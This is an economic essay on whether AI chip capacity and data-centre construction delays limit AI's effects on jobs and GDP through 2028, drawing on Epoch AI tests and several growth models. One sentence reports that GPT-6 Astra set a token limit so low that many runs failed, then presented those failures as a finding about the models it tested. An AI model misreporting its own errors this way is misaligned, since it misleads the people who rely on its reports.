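AI models succeed far less often on long tasks than on short ones. In August Claude Fable 5 met every criterion on 3% of 91 tasks drawn from multi-week office projects, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. The projects were spread over thousands of emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts. On 31 of the tasks, no model met even half the criteria. Models are also getting faster. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on computer tasks at about 40 minutes each, while its predecessor scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. If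 the scores are treated as success rates, the newer model completes about 1.1 tasks per agent-hour and the older one about 0.5, so the same number of agents would do about twice as much work.

Somebody also has to check the results. Suppose 75 million agents run nonstop and each hour of their work takes a person five minutes to review. Reviewing it all would take 26 million full-time workers. Companies can let agents check one another, but an agent may miss a mistake that another agent made.

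Most jobs include tasks that an agent on a computer can't do. For example, an agent could write all of a surveyor's reports, but the firm would still need the surveyor. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers the newest Claude model almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, but notes that this standard leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

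Agents will also be idle for part of the week. They wait for people to answer questions or approve payments, and a support agent has nothing to do when nobody calls.

Developers will also keep many of the chips for training and experiments, as OpenAI did with more than half of its computing power in 2025.

A million agents may be less useful than a million workers. Epoch AI argues that even with millions of automated researchers, the difficulty of dividing up the work and combining the results could limit progress. Customer emails are easy to divide among agents, but a single building design is much harder to split up because each part depends on the others.

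### A test on real work

Epoch AI has tested models on its own employees' work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported the October results. Six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and use tools, and graders held their work to the standards Epoch AI applies to its staff. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely leave the task to the model.

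The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. A human employee who submitted any of this work would have had it rejected or sent back for changes. The models may have met the easier criteria and missed the hard ones, so the score doesn't mean AI could do 65% of the job.

The failures were often due to poor judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart. Models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis.

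Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models Epoch AI tested in November, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met its standard for an employee. Those two models led Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities, so doing well on ordinary benchmarks wasn't enough to meet the standard.

The test covers few tasks at one research organisation, whose work may be harder to automate than typical office work. It also leaves out some successes. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task before the October round because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If testers remove tasks once models can do them, the average for the remaining tasks can stay low while AI takes over more of the job.

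Progress may therefore look sudden to employers. A model that improves from 65% to 90% accuracy still needs a person to find its mistakes, but a company could stop checking if the model gained the last ten points. Computing power can help a little by letting a model make several attempts and choose the best, but only if it can recognise the best one.

### Enough chips for ten million jobs

Suppose agents took over all the work of ten million American knowledge workers, a tenth of the total. That would be a very large effect by the end of 2028. If one agent-hour replaced one human hour, it would take 2.4 million agents running nonstop, or 7% of Epoch AI's lowest frontier estimate. The next table allows for chips that are late or used for other purposes.

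| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Agents the chips could run | 33 million | 171 million |
| With 80% of chips installed | 26 million | 137 million |
| Share serving customers' agents | 20% | 44% |
| Agents available | 5.3 million | 60 million |
| Agent-hours per human hour replaced | 2.2 | 25 |

In the low case, capacity would run out if agents needed more than 2.2 hours to replace an hour of human work. Failed attempts could easily use up that margin. Restricting the work to office hours could also use it up, because ten million jobs done at the same time of day would need ten million agents at once. Neither would be a problem in the high case. Both cases overstate the available capacity by assuming that all the agents serve American employers, but they also leave out cheaper models, which could do the simpler parts of these jobs with a small fraction of the hardware.

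Money could be a tighter limit than chips. Replacing ten million people's working time would cost about $940 billion a year at $45 an hour, or about $320 billion at $15.40 an hour. Li and Bye calculate that the leading developers' annualised revenue would reach roughly $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it kept growing fivefold a year. At the higher rate, these ten million jobs alone would account for nearly all of that revenue.

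The claim that limited capacity will prevent large effects on jobs by 2028 is therefore too strong. It would be right if most of the work required the most expensive models, several agent-hours for each human hour and chips that developers preferred to use for research. Judging by the November test results, a more immediate obstacle is that the models cannot finish office work to an acceptable standard. Capacity matters more for larger changes. Replacing all 100 million American knowledge workers would take 24 million agents, even at one agent-hour per human hour. The high case allows for that many, but it is more than four times what the low case allows.

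## How the pace of construction changes forecasts of growth and jobs

Economists treat computing capacity differently when they forecast AI's effect on growth and jobs. Some assume that firms will have chips when they want them. Others model how fast companies can install chips, or ask what people will earn when AI can do their work but compute is finite. A six-month construction delay can therefore greatly change one forecast without affecting another.

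### Estimates that assume the chips exist

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made the best-known cautious estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025). He estimates total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. In his model,

*productivity gain = share of tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks*

Drawing on earlier research, Acemoglu assumed that AI could affect about 20% of the work done in the United States, and that using it would be profitable for 23% of that work within ten years. AI would then affect 4.6% of all US work. With an average cost saving of about 14% on that work, productivity would rise by 0.66% over the decade.

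This equation has no term for chips, so slower construction changes the forecast only if the forecaster lowers one of the two inputs. If expensive compute halved the share of tasks affected, the gain would fall from 0.66% to 0.33%. That loss is small because the original gain is small. If AI affected 30% of tasks and saved 30% on each, the gain would be 9%, and the same halving would reduce it by 4.5 percentage points.

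Acemoglu's estimate that 23% of exposed tasks can be profitably automated within ten years takes costs into account. It comes from a study of when a computer vision system would be cheaper than a worker. But most of the cost of such a system is in developing it, whereas an agent needs time on scarce chips for every task. Acemoglu's inputs also predate capable agents, so his estimate that AI will affect 4.6% of all tasks now looks low.

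### Compute as a stock

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes a model of the world economy that users can run with their own assumptions. It treats compute as a stock that investment builds up and wear and obsolescence run down:

*yearly change in compute = new compute − depreciation rate × existing compute*

The stock of computing hardware depreciates by about 30% a year. Better algorithms make the whole stock more useful at once, while better chips help only when somebody buys them.

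GATE makes fast growth expensive. Let *g* be the compute added in a year as a share of the existing stock. Rearranged, the model's cost equation is

*total cost ÷ normal price = ((1 + a × g)^χ − 1) ÷ (χ × a × g)*

where *a* sets how soon bottlenecks start to raise costs and *χ* how steeply they do so. Epoch AI considers values of *χ* above 2, partly because a chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to build. The table uses invented values, *a* = 1 and *χ* = 3.

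| Compute added in a year | Cost relative to normal price |
|---|---|
| 50% of the stock | 1.6 times |
| 100% | 2.3 times |
| 240% | 5.3 times |

GATE represents slower construction with a higher *a*. Each dollar then buys less compute, so it is worth spreading the build-out over more years. The investor can always build faster by spending more, which is realistic for overtime on a building site but not for a transformer that takes three years to arrive. GATE also has a single planner who invests in everybody's interest, so the model leaves out the risk that lenders lose confidence.

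The model then converts compute into automation. Nothing new happens until training compute reaches a starting level. After that,

*share automated = initial share + (1 − initial share) × (log C − log start) ÷ (log T − log start)*

where *C* is the compute behind the best model, with an allowance for running it longer on hard tasks, and *T* is enough to automate everything. Because the formula uses logarithms, every tenfold increase automates the same additional share of tasks. Suppose the starting level is a millionth of *T* and 5% of tasks are already automated. Having half the planned compute would then lower the automated share by about five percentage points. But it would also halve the number of AI workers available for the tasks that AI can do. In GATE, a delay therefore reduces the amount of AI work much more than the range of tasks AI can attempt.

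### When compute sets the value of labour

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, considers a more distant future in which AI can do any job if it has enough compute. Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, starts from

*work done = human labour + compute ÷ compute needed per unit of work*

Compute is finite but keeps growing, and eventually AI does some of every kind of work that growth depends on. In the simplest case, where AI competes with people in everything,

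*output = A × (AI compute + compute needed to replace all workers)*

*wage = A × compute needed to replace that worker*

*A* is the output that one unit of compute produces. People still earn a wage because each worker frees compute for other uses.

To see what slower construction does here, suppose that replacing all workers would take 100 units of compute.

| AI compute | Output | Total wages | Workers' share of income |
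|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 × A | 100 × A | 50% |
| 500 (slow construction) | 600 × A | 100 × A | 17% |
| 1,000 (fast construction) | 1,100 × A | 100 × A | 9% |

Workers earn the same pay with slow construction as with fast construction, but that pay is a larger share of a smaller economy. This is less reassuring than Flight's argument that scarce compute will protect workers, which applies to the period before AI can do all the essential work. Slow construction prolongs that period, but this may not help workers, since Restrepo expects average wages to end up higher than they were before such AI existed.

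The model describes a long-run limit, and it would be a mistake to read it as a forecast for 2028, when AI will probably still be unable to do many jobs. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, changes one assumption that matters for the nearer future. Moravec's paradox is the observation that computers find movement and perception harder than mathematics. If some essential physical task stays out of reach at any price, then

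*output growth = (1 − β) × compute growth + β × (growth in workers + growth in their productivity)*

where *β* is the weight of physical work in the economy. At *β* = 0.5, halving compute cuts output by 29%, and workers receive half of all income however fast companies build.

### A six-month delay

How much compute a delay costs depends on how fast capacity was supposed to grow:

*share of planned capacity = 1 ÷ (yearly growth factor)^(delay in years)*

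Epoch AI estimates that capacity to serve a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, if all planned capacity arrives six months late, then on any date the world will have about 54% of the capacity planned for that date (1 ÷ 3.4^0.5).

| What is growing | Growth per year | Left after a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre power, 2025–2028 (Morgan Stanley) | 1.6-fold | 79% |
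| AI computing power, past year (Epoch AI) | 2.6-fold | 62% |
| Capacity to serve a fixed model (Epoch AI) | 3.4-fold | 54% |
| Capacity for agents, past year (Epoch AI) | 4.6-fold | 47% |

The effect in the first row is much milder because much of the growth in computing comes from better chips, which do more computing per gigawatt. A data centre that opens late can also use newer chips than its owner planned, which recovers part of the loss.

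The next table shows three paths to the end of 2028 at 3.4-fold growth, with capacity at the end of 2026 set to 100. On the delayed path, no new capacity opens in the first half of 2027, and growth then resumes at its previous pace. On the halted path, construction stays on schedule through 2027, but no new capacity opens in 2028, for instance because investors withdrew a year or more earlier.

| Date | On time | Six months late | Halted |
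|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mid-2027 | 184 | 100 | 184 |
| End of 2027 | 340 | 184 | 340 |
| Mid-2028 | 627 | 340 | 340 |
| End of 2028 | 1,156 | 627 | 340 |

At the end of 2028, the halted path has 29% of planned capacity. This 71% shortfall is far larger than the 17% in the earlier example of a funding stop, which measured capacity in gigawatts and let half of 2028's sites open. If chips also wore out at GATE's rate of 30% a year and were not replaced, capacity on the halted path would fall to 238.

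Average capacity in 2028 is 667 if construction is on time, 362 with the delay and 340 with the halt, so the delayed and halted paths are closer over the whole year than at their end points. A delay that starts in 2027 therefore reduces AI work in 2028 almost as much as a complete halt that starts in 2028. The difference comes in 2029, when capacity keeps growing with the delay but not with the halt.

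Assuming that every project runs six months late is also more pessimistic than the evidence on construction supports. SynMax thought nearly 40% of US projects due in 2026 were at risk. If 40% of capacity worldwide opened six months late and the rest opened on time, the world would have 82% of its planned capacity.

### Efficiency and adoption

Suppose that each year, better models and software halve the compute a task needs. This rate is roughly in line with studies cited in the *GATE* paper, which found that the compute needed to train a model to a given standard halves every 9 to 16 months. Suppose also that firms have a limited amount of work for AI. At the end of 2026 they want 100 units, exactly as much as the chips can do, and their demand then doubles or triples each year.

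| Work done at the end of 2028 | On time | Six months late | Halted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited demand, no efficiency gains | 1,156 | 627 | 340 |
| Unlimited demand, compute per task halves yearly | 4,624 | 2,508 | 1,360 |
| Demand triples yearly, no efficiency gains | 900 | 627 | 340 |
| Demand doubles yearly, no efficiency gains | 400 | 400 | 340 |
| Demand triples yearly, compute per task halves yearly | 900 | 900 | 900 |

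Efficiency gains help both paths equally, so the delayed path stays at 54% of the on-time path. But the gains are so large that even the halted path does more work with them than the on-time path does without them. Efficiency would have to improve by an extra 36% a year to make up for the six-month delay by the end of 2028.

Slow adoption also reduces the effect of a delay. If demand only doubles each year, the delayed path has more than enough chips, and even the halt prevents only 15% of the work. In the last row, construction makes no difference. That row understates the effect of the halt, because firms usually want more tasks done when tasks become cheaper, as Uber's experience with agents showed.

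The rate of efficiency gains is uncertain. Epoch AI's figure of a 13-fold yearly fall in the cost of a given level of performance overstates them, because it also includes cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey estimate that quality-adjusted AI production in the United States grew by more than 2,000% a year in 2024 and 2025, and that algorithms contributed more than either new data centres or better chips (Marginal Revolution, *AI in gdp*, 2026). This kind of quality index is hard to interpret, because a model that is twenty times "better" seldom saves a firm twenty times as much money.

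Efficiency may also depend on construction, because developers find better algorithms by running experiments, which use chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that algorithmic progress has historically depended on a growing supply of compute. They calculate that AI research could keep accelerating without more compute or researchers only if each one-point gain on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities made that research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the actual effect at 9%, though it seems to be rising. On these figures, a construction delay would slow research as well as the use of AI. If the effect passed 15%, algorithms could keep improving faster and faster even on the halted path, and data-centre delays would matter much less.

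### What AI investment adds to GDP

Spending on data centres also counts directly towards GDP, and its contribution to growth depends much more on how much it changes from year to year than on its level. Epoch AI found that AI infrastructure's share of US GDP had doubled, from 0.7% to 1.4%. If the share stayed at 1.4%, AI investment would still be enormous but would add almost nothing to the next year's growth. A delay that only stopped spending from rising would therefore remove the boost to growth.

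The boost is smaller than the investment because of imports. National accountants compute

*GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports*

When an American company buys a server from Mexico, the purchase is added to GDP as investment and the same amount is subtracted as an import. Early claims about the boom often did not subtract imports. For example, the Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of the growth in US demand in the first half of 2025. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, found that technology investment contributed more than 1 percentage point to annualised growth in the first quarter of that year, but only about 0.3 points after subtracting imports. In the next two quarters, it contributed 0.6 and 0.2 points net of imports, while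 consumer spending contributed 1.7 and 2.4 points.

The pattern was even clearer in the third quarter of 2026. US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3%, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The first estimate was 3.4%, and Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the revision to consumer spending, software and the AI build-out. In the first estimate, investment in information-processing equipment grew at a rate of 37.4%, as Wiseman (2026) reported in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*. But Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) shows that AI-related imports subtracted about as much from GDP growth as AI-related investment added.

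Counting only imports leads to the opposite mistake. Analysts at the firm Euler calculated for the Russian newspaper Kommersant that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 points off growth that quarter, and the newspaper concluded that AI was holding the economy back. But the same machines also added a similar amount to growth as investment, so growth would have been about the same without the boom.

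Data-centre shells and power stations are an exception, because they have to be built in the United States. Construction delays also affect them most directly. But the workers and materials may come from other projects. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, points out that investment in structures other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025 and that businesses in some areas can't find construction workers. If data centres are drawing workers from other projects, slower data-centre construction would free some of them for housing or factories, and GDP would fall by less than the lost AI spending. High interest rates could also explain part of the decline in investment in other structures, and Baker doubts that AI is the main reason rates have risen.

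### Nvidia's missing income

Subtracting imports may remove too much from US GDP, according to Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026). Nvidia designs chips in the United States, pays foreign contractors to make them and sells them to server makers abroad. American data-centre owners then import the servers. In Epoch AI's simplified example, a contractor charges Nvidia $10,000 for a chip, Nvidia sells it for $40,000, and the American buyer pays $50,000 for it once it is in a server.

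| Entry in US GDP | What should count | What the statistics record |
|---|---|---|
| Investment by the data-centre owner | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |
| Export of Nvidia's contribution | +$30,000 | 0 |
| Import of the finished server | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Effect on GDP | +$30,000 | 0 |

Nvidia's chip never leaves an American port, so customs officials record no export of goods. Nobody pays Nvidia separately for the chip's design, so there is no export of intellectual property either. Most of Apple's profits do count towards GDP, because Apple adds its markup to a phone after importing it, or a foreign subsidiary pays the markup to the American parent.

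Epoch AI estimates that official figures have understated recent US growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year. The claim is credible because Epoch AI looked for Nvidia's income in each category where it might belong, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis confirmed the analysis. Carpinelli and colleagues had mentioned the possibility in a footnote seven months earlier. The size of the understatement is less certain because Epoch AI uses the operating profit that Nvidia books in the United States as a stand-in for the value missing from GDP.

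In September 2025, Goldman Sachs economists calculated that AI had added about $160 billion to "true GDP" since 2022, Fortune (2025) reported. They thought official statistics missed most of it, because a chip counts only when somebody sells the final product that contains it. This gap may overlap with the one Epoch AI found, so adding the two could count some output twice.

Epoch AI calculates that by the end of 2028, official statistics could understate annual GDP growth by almost two percentage points. That assumes Nvidia's profits keep growing exponentially, which depends on customers continuing to build data centres. If they stopped, the statistics would understate the downturn instead. If Nvidia's American income fell by $100 billion in a year, true GDP would fall by about 0.3%, but the official figure would not show that loss.

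Gross domestic income, an alternative measure that adds up wages, profits and taxes, does include Nvidia's profits. It grew at 4.4% in the third quarter of 2026, barely faster than GDP. This neither confirms nor refutes Epoch AI's estimate, because gross domestic income has larger errors, such as missing income that people hide from tax authorities.

### Why investment is weak evidence of productivity

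Building a data centre adds to GDP even if the centre later stands empty, so investment figures show only what companies expect from AI, and the actual gains have to be measured with productivity figures. Even a productive data centre's contribution can be hard to see in the statistics. A household's payment for a chatbot counts as consumption, but a car maker's payment is a business cost, and GDP rises only if the car maker produces more or better cars.

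Rising prices also inflate the dollar figures for investment. Baker reports that prices for computers and related equipment rose at a 13.1% annual rate in the third quarter.

If AI were already raising productivity across the economy, the gains should appear first in the industries that can use it most, such as finance and professional services. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), compares these industries with less exposed ones. Output per hour grew faster in the most exposed group, but the trends in all groups had been fairly steady. A widening gap between the groups would be better evidence that AI is raising productivity than any figure for capital spending. The lack of a widening gap in mid-2026 doesn't rule out later gains, since companies usually invest in a new technology years before they see a return.

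Carpinelli and colleagues expect services from new data centres to add about as much to GDP within months as the investment did. They calculate that a rack costing $4.5 million to install earns $6.6–10.1 million a year at published rental prices. At 130 kilowatts per rack, that is $51–78 billion a year per gigawatt, whereas SemiAnalysis estimated in late 2025 that AI clouds earned $10–12 billion a year per gigawatt. Large customers negotiate long contracts far below list price, so SemiAnalysis's estimate is much closer to what a typical site earns. The services will matter for growth, but their contribution will probably take years to match that of the investment. A construction delay postpones that contribution by at least as long as it delays the opening.

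### Published forecasts

The most recent forecasts cover only the near term. *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"* (Chinn, 2026) reports an estimate of 2.9% annualised US growth for the last quarter of 2026. Forecasters base such estimates on data that are already coming in, so they don't need to make assumptions about data centres in 2028. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, predicted in early 2026 that AI investment would add 0.4 percentage points to US growth, according to Kommersant. That forecast concerns construction spending, so it could be right even if the data centres were never used.

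Longer forecasts mostly concern the use of AI. In September 2025 the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projected that generative AI would raise US GDP by 1.5% by 2035. Goldman Sachs estimated in August 2025 that AI would displace 6–7% of American workers if firms adopted it widely, and that unemployment would be half a percentage point higher during the transition. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected the same summer that total employment would grow by 3.1% between 2024 and 2034. All three forecasts are more than a year old, and AI models have improved a lot since then. The executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed looked only three years ahead.

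| Forecast | Result | What drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Economics, 2026 | AI investment adds 0.4 points to growth | construction and equipment spending |
| Acemoglu, 2025 | productivity up 0.66% over ten years | tasks affected and cost savings |
| Penn Wharton, 2025 | GDP up 1.5% by 2035 | tasks affected, savings and adoption |
| Goldman Sachs, 2025 | 6–7% of workers displaced | wide adoption |
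| Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2025 | employment up 3.1% by 2034 | trends by industry and occupation |
| Executives in four countries, 2026 | productivity up 1.4%, employment down 0.7% in three years | firms' own expectations |

None of these results comes from an explicit limit on chips or electricity. Of the models discussed here, only GATE simulates how capacity builds up, and its results depend on the assumptions each user enters.

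This omission doesn't matter for the smaller forecasts. If American employers cut employment by 0.7%, as the executives expect, about 1.1 million jobs would be lost. At one agent-hour per human hour, replacing those workers would take roughly 270,000 agents running nonstop. The low case in the previous section has 5.3 million available, and a six-month delay would still leave 2.9 million. The omission matters more for CitriniResearch's scenario of 10.2% unemployment by mid-2028, which implies roughly ten million more people out of work. Replacing them would take 2.4 million agents, more than four-fifths of those available in the delayed low case. If each human hour took even an hour and a quarter of agent time, there wouldn't be enough agents.
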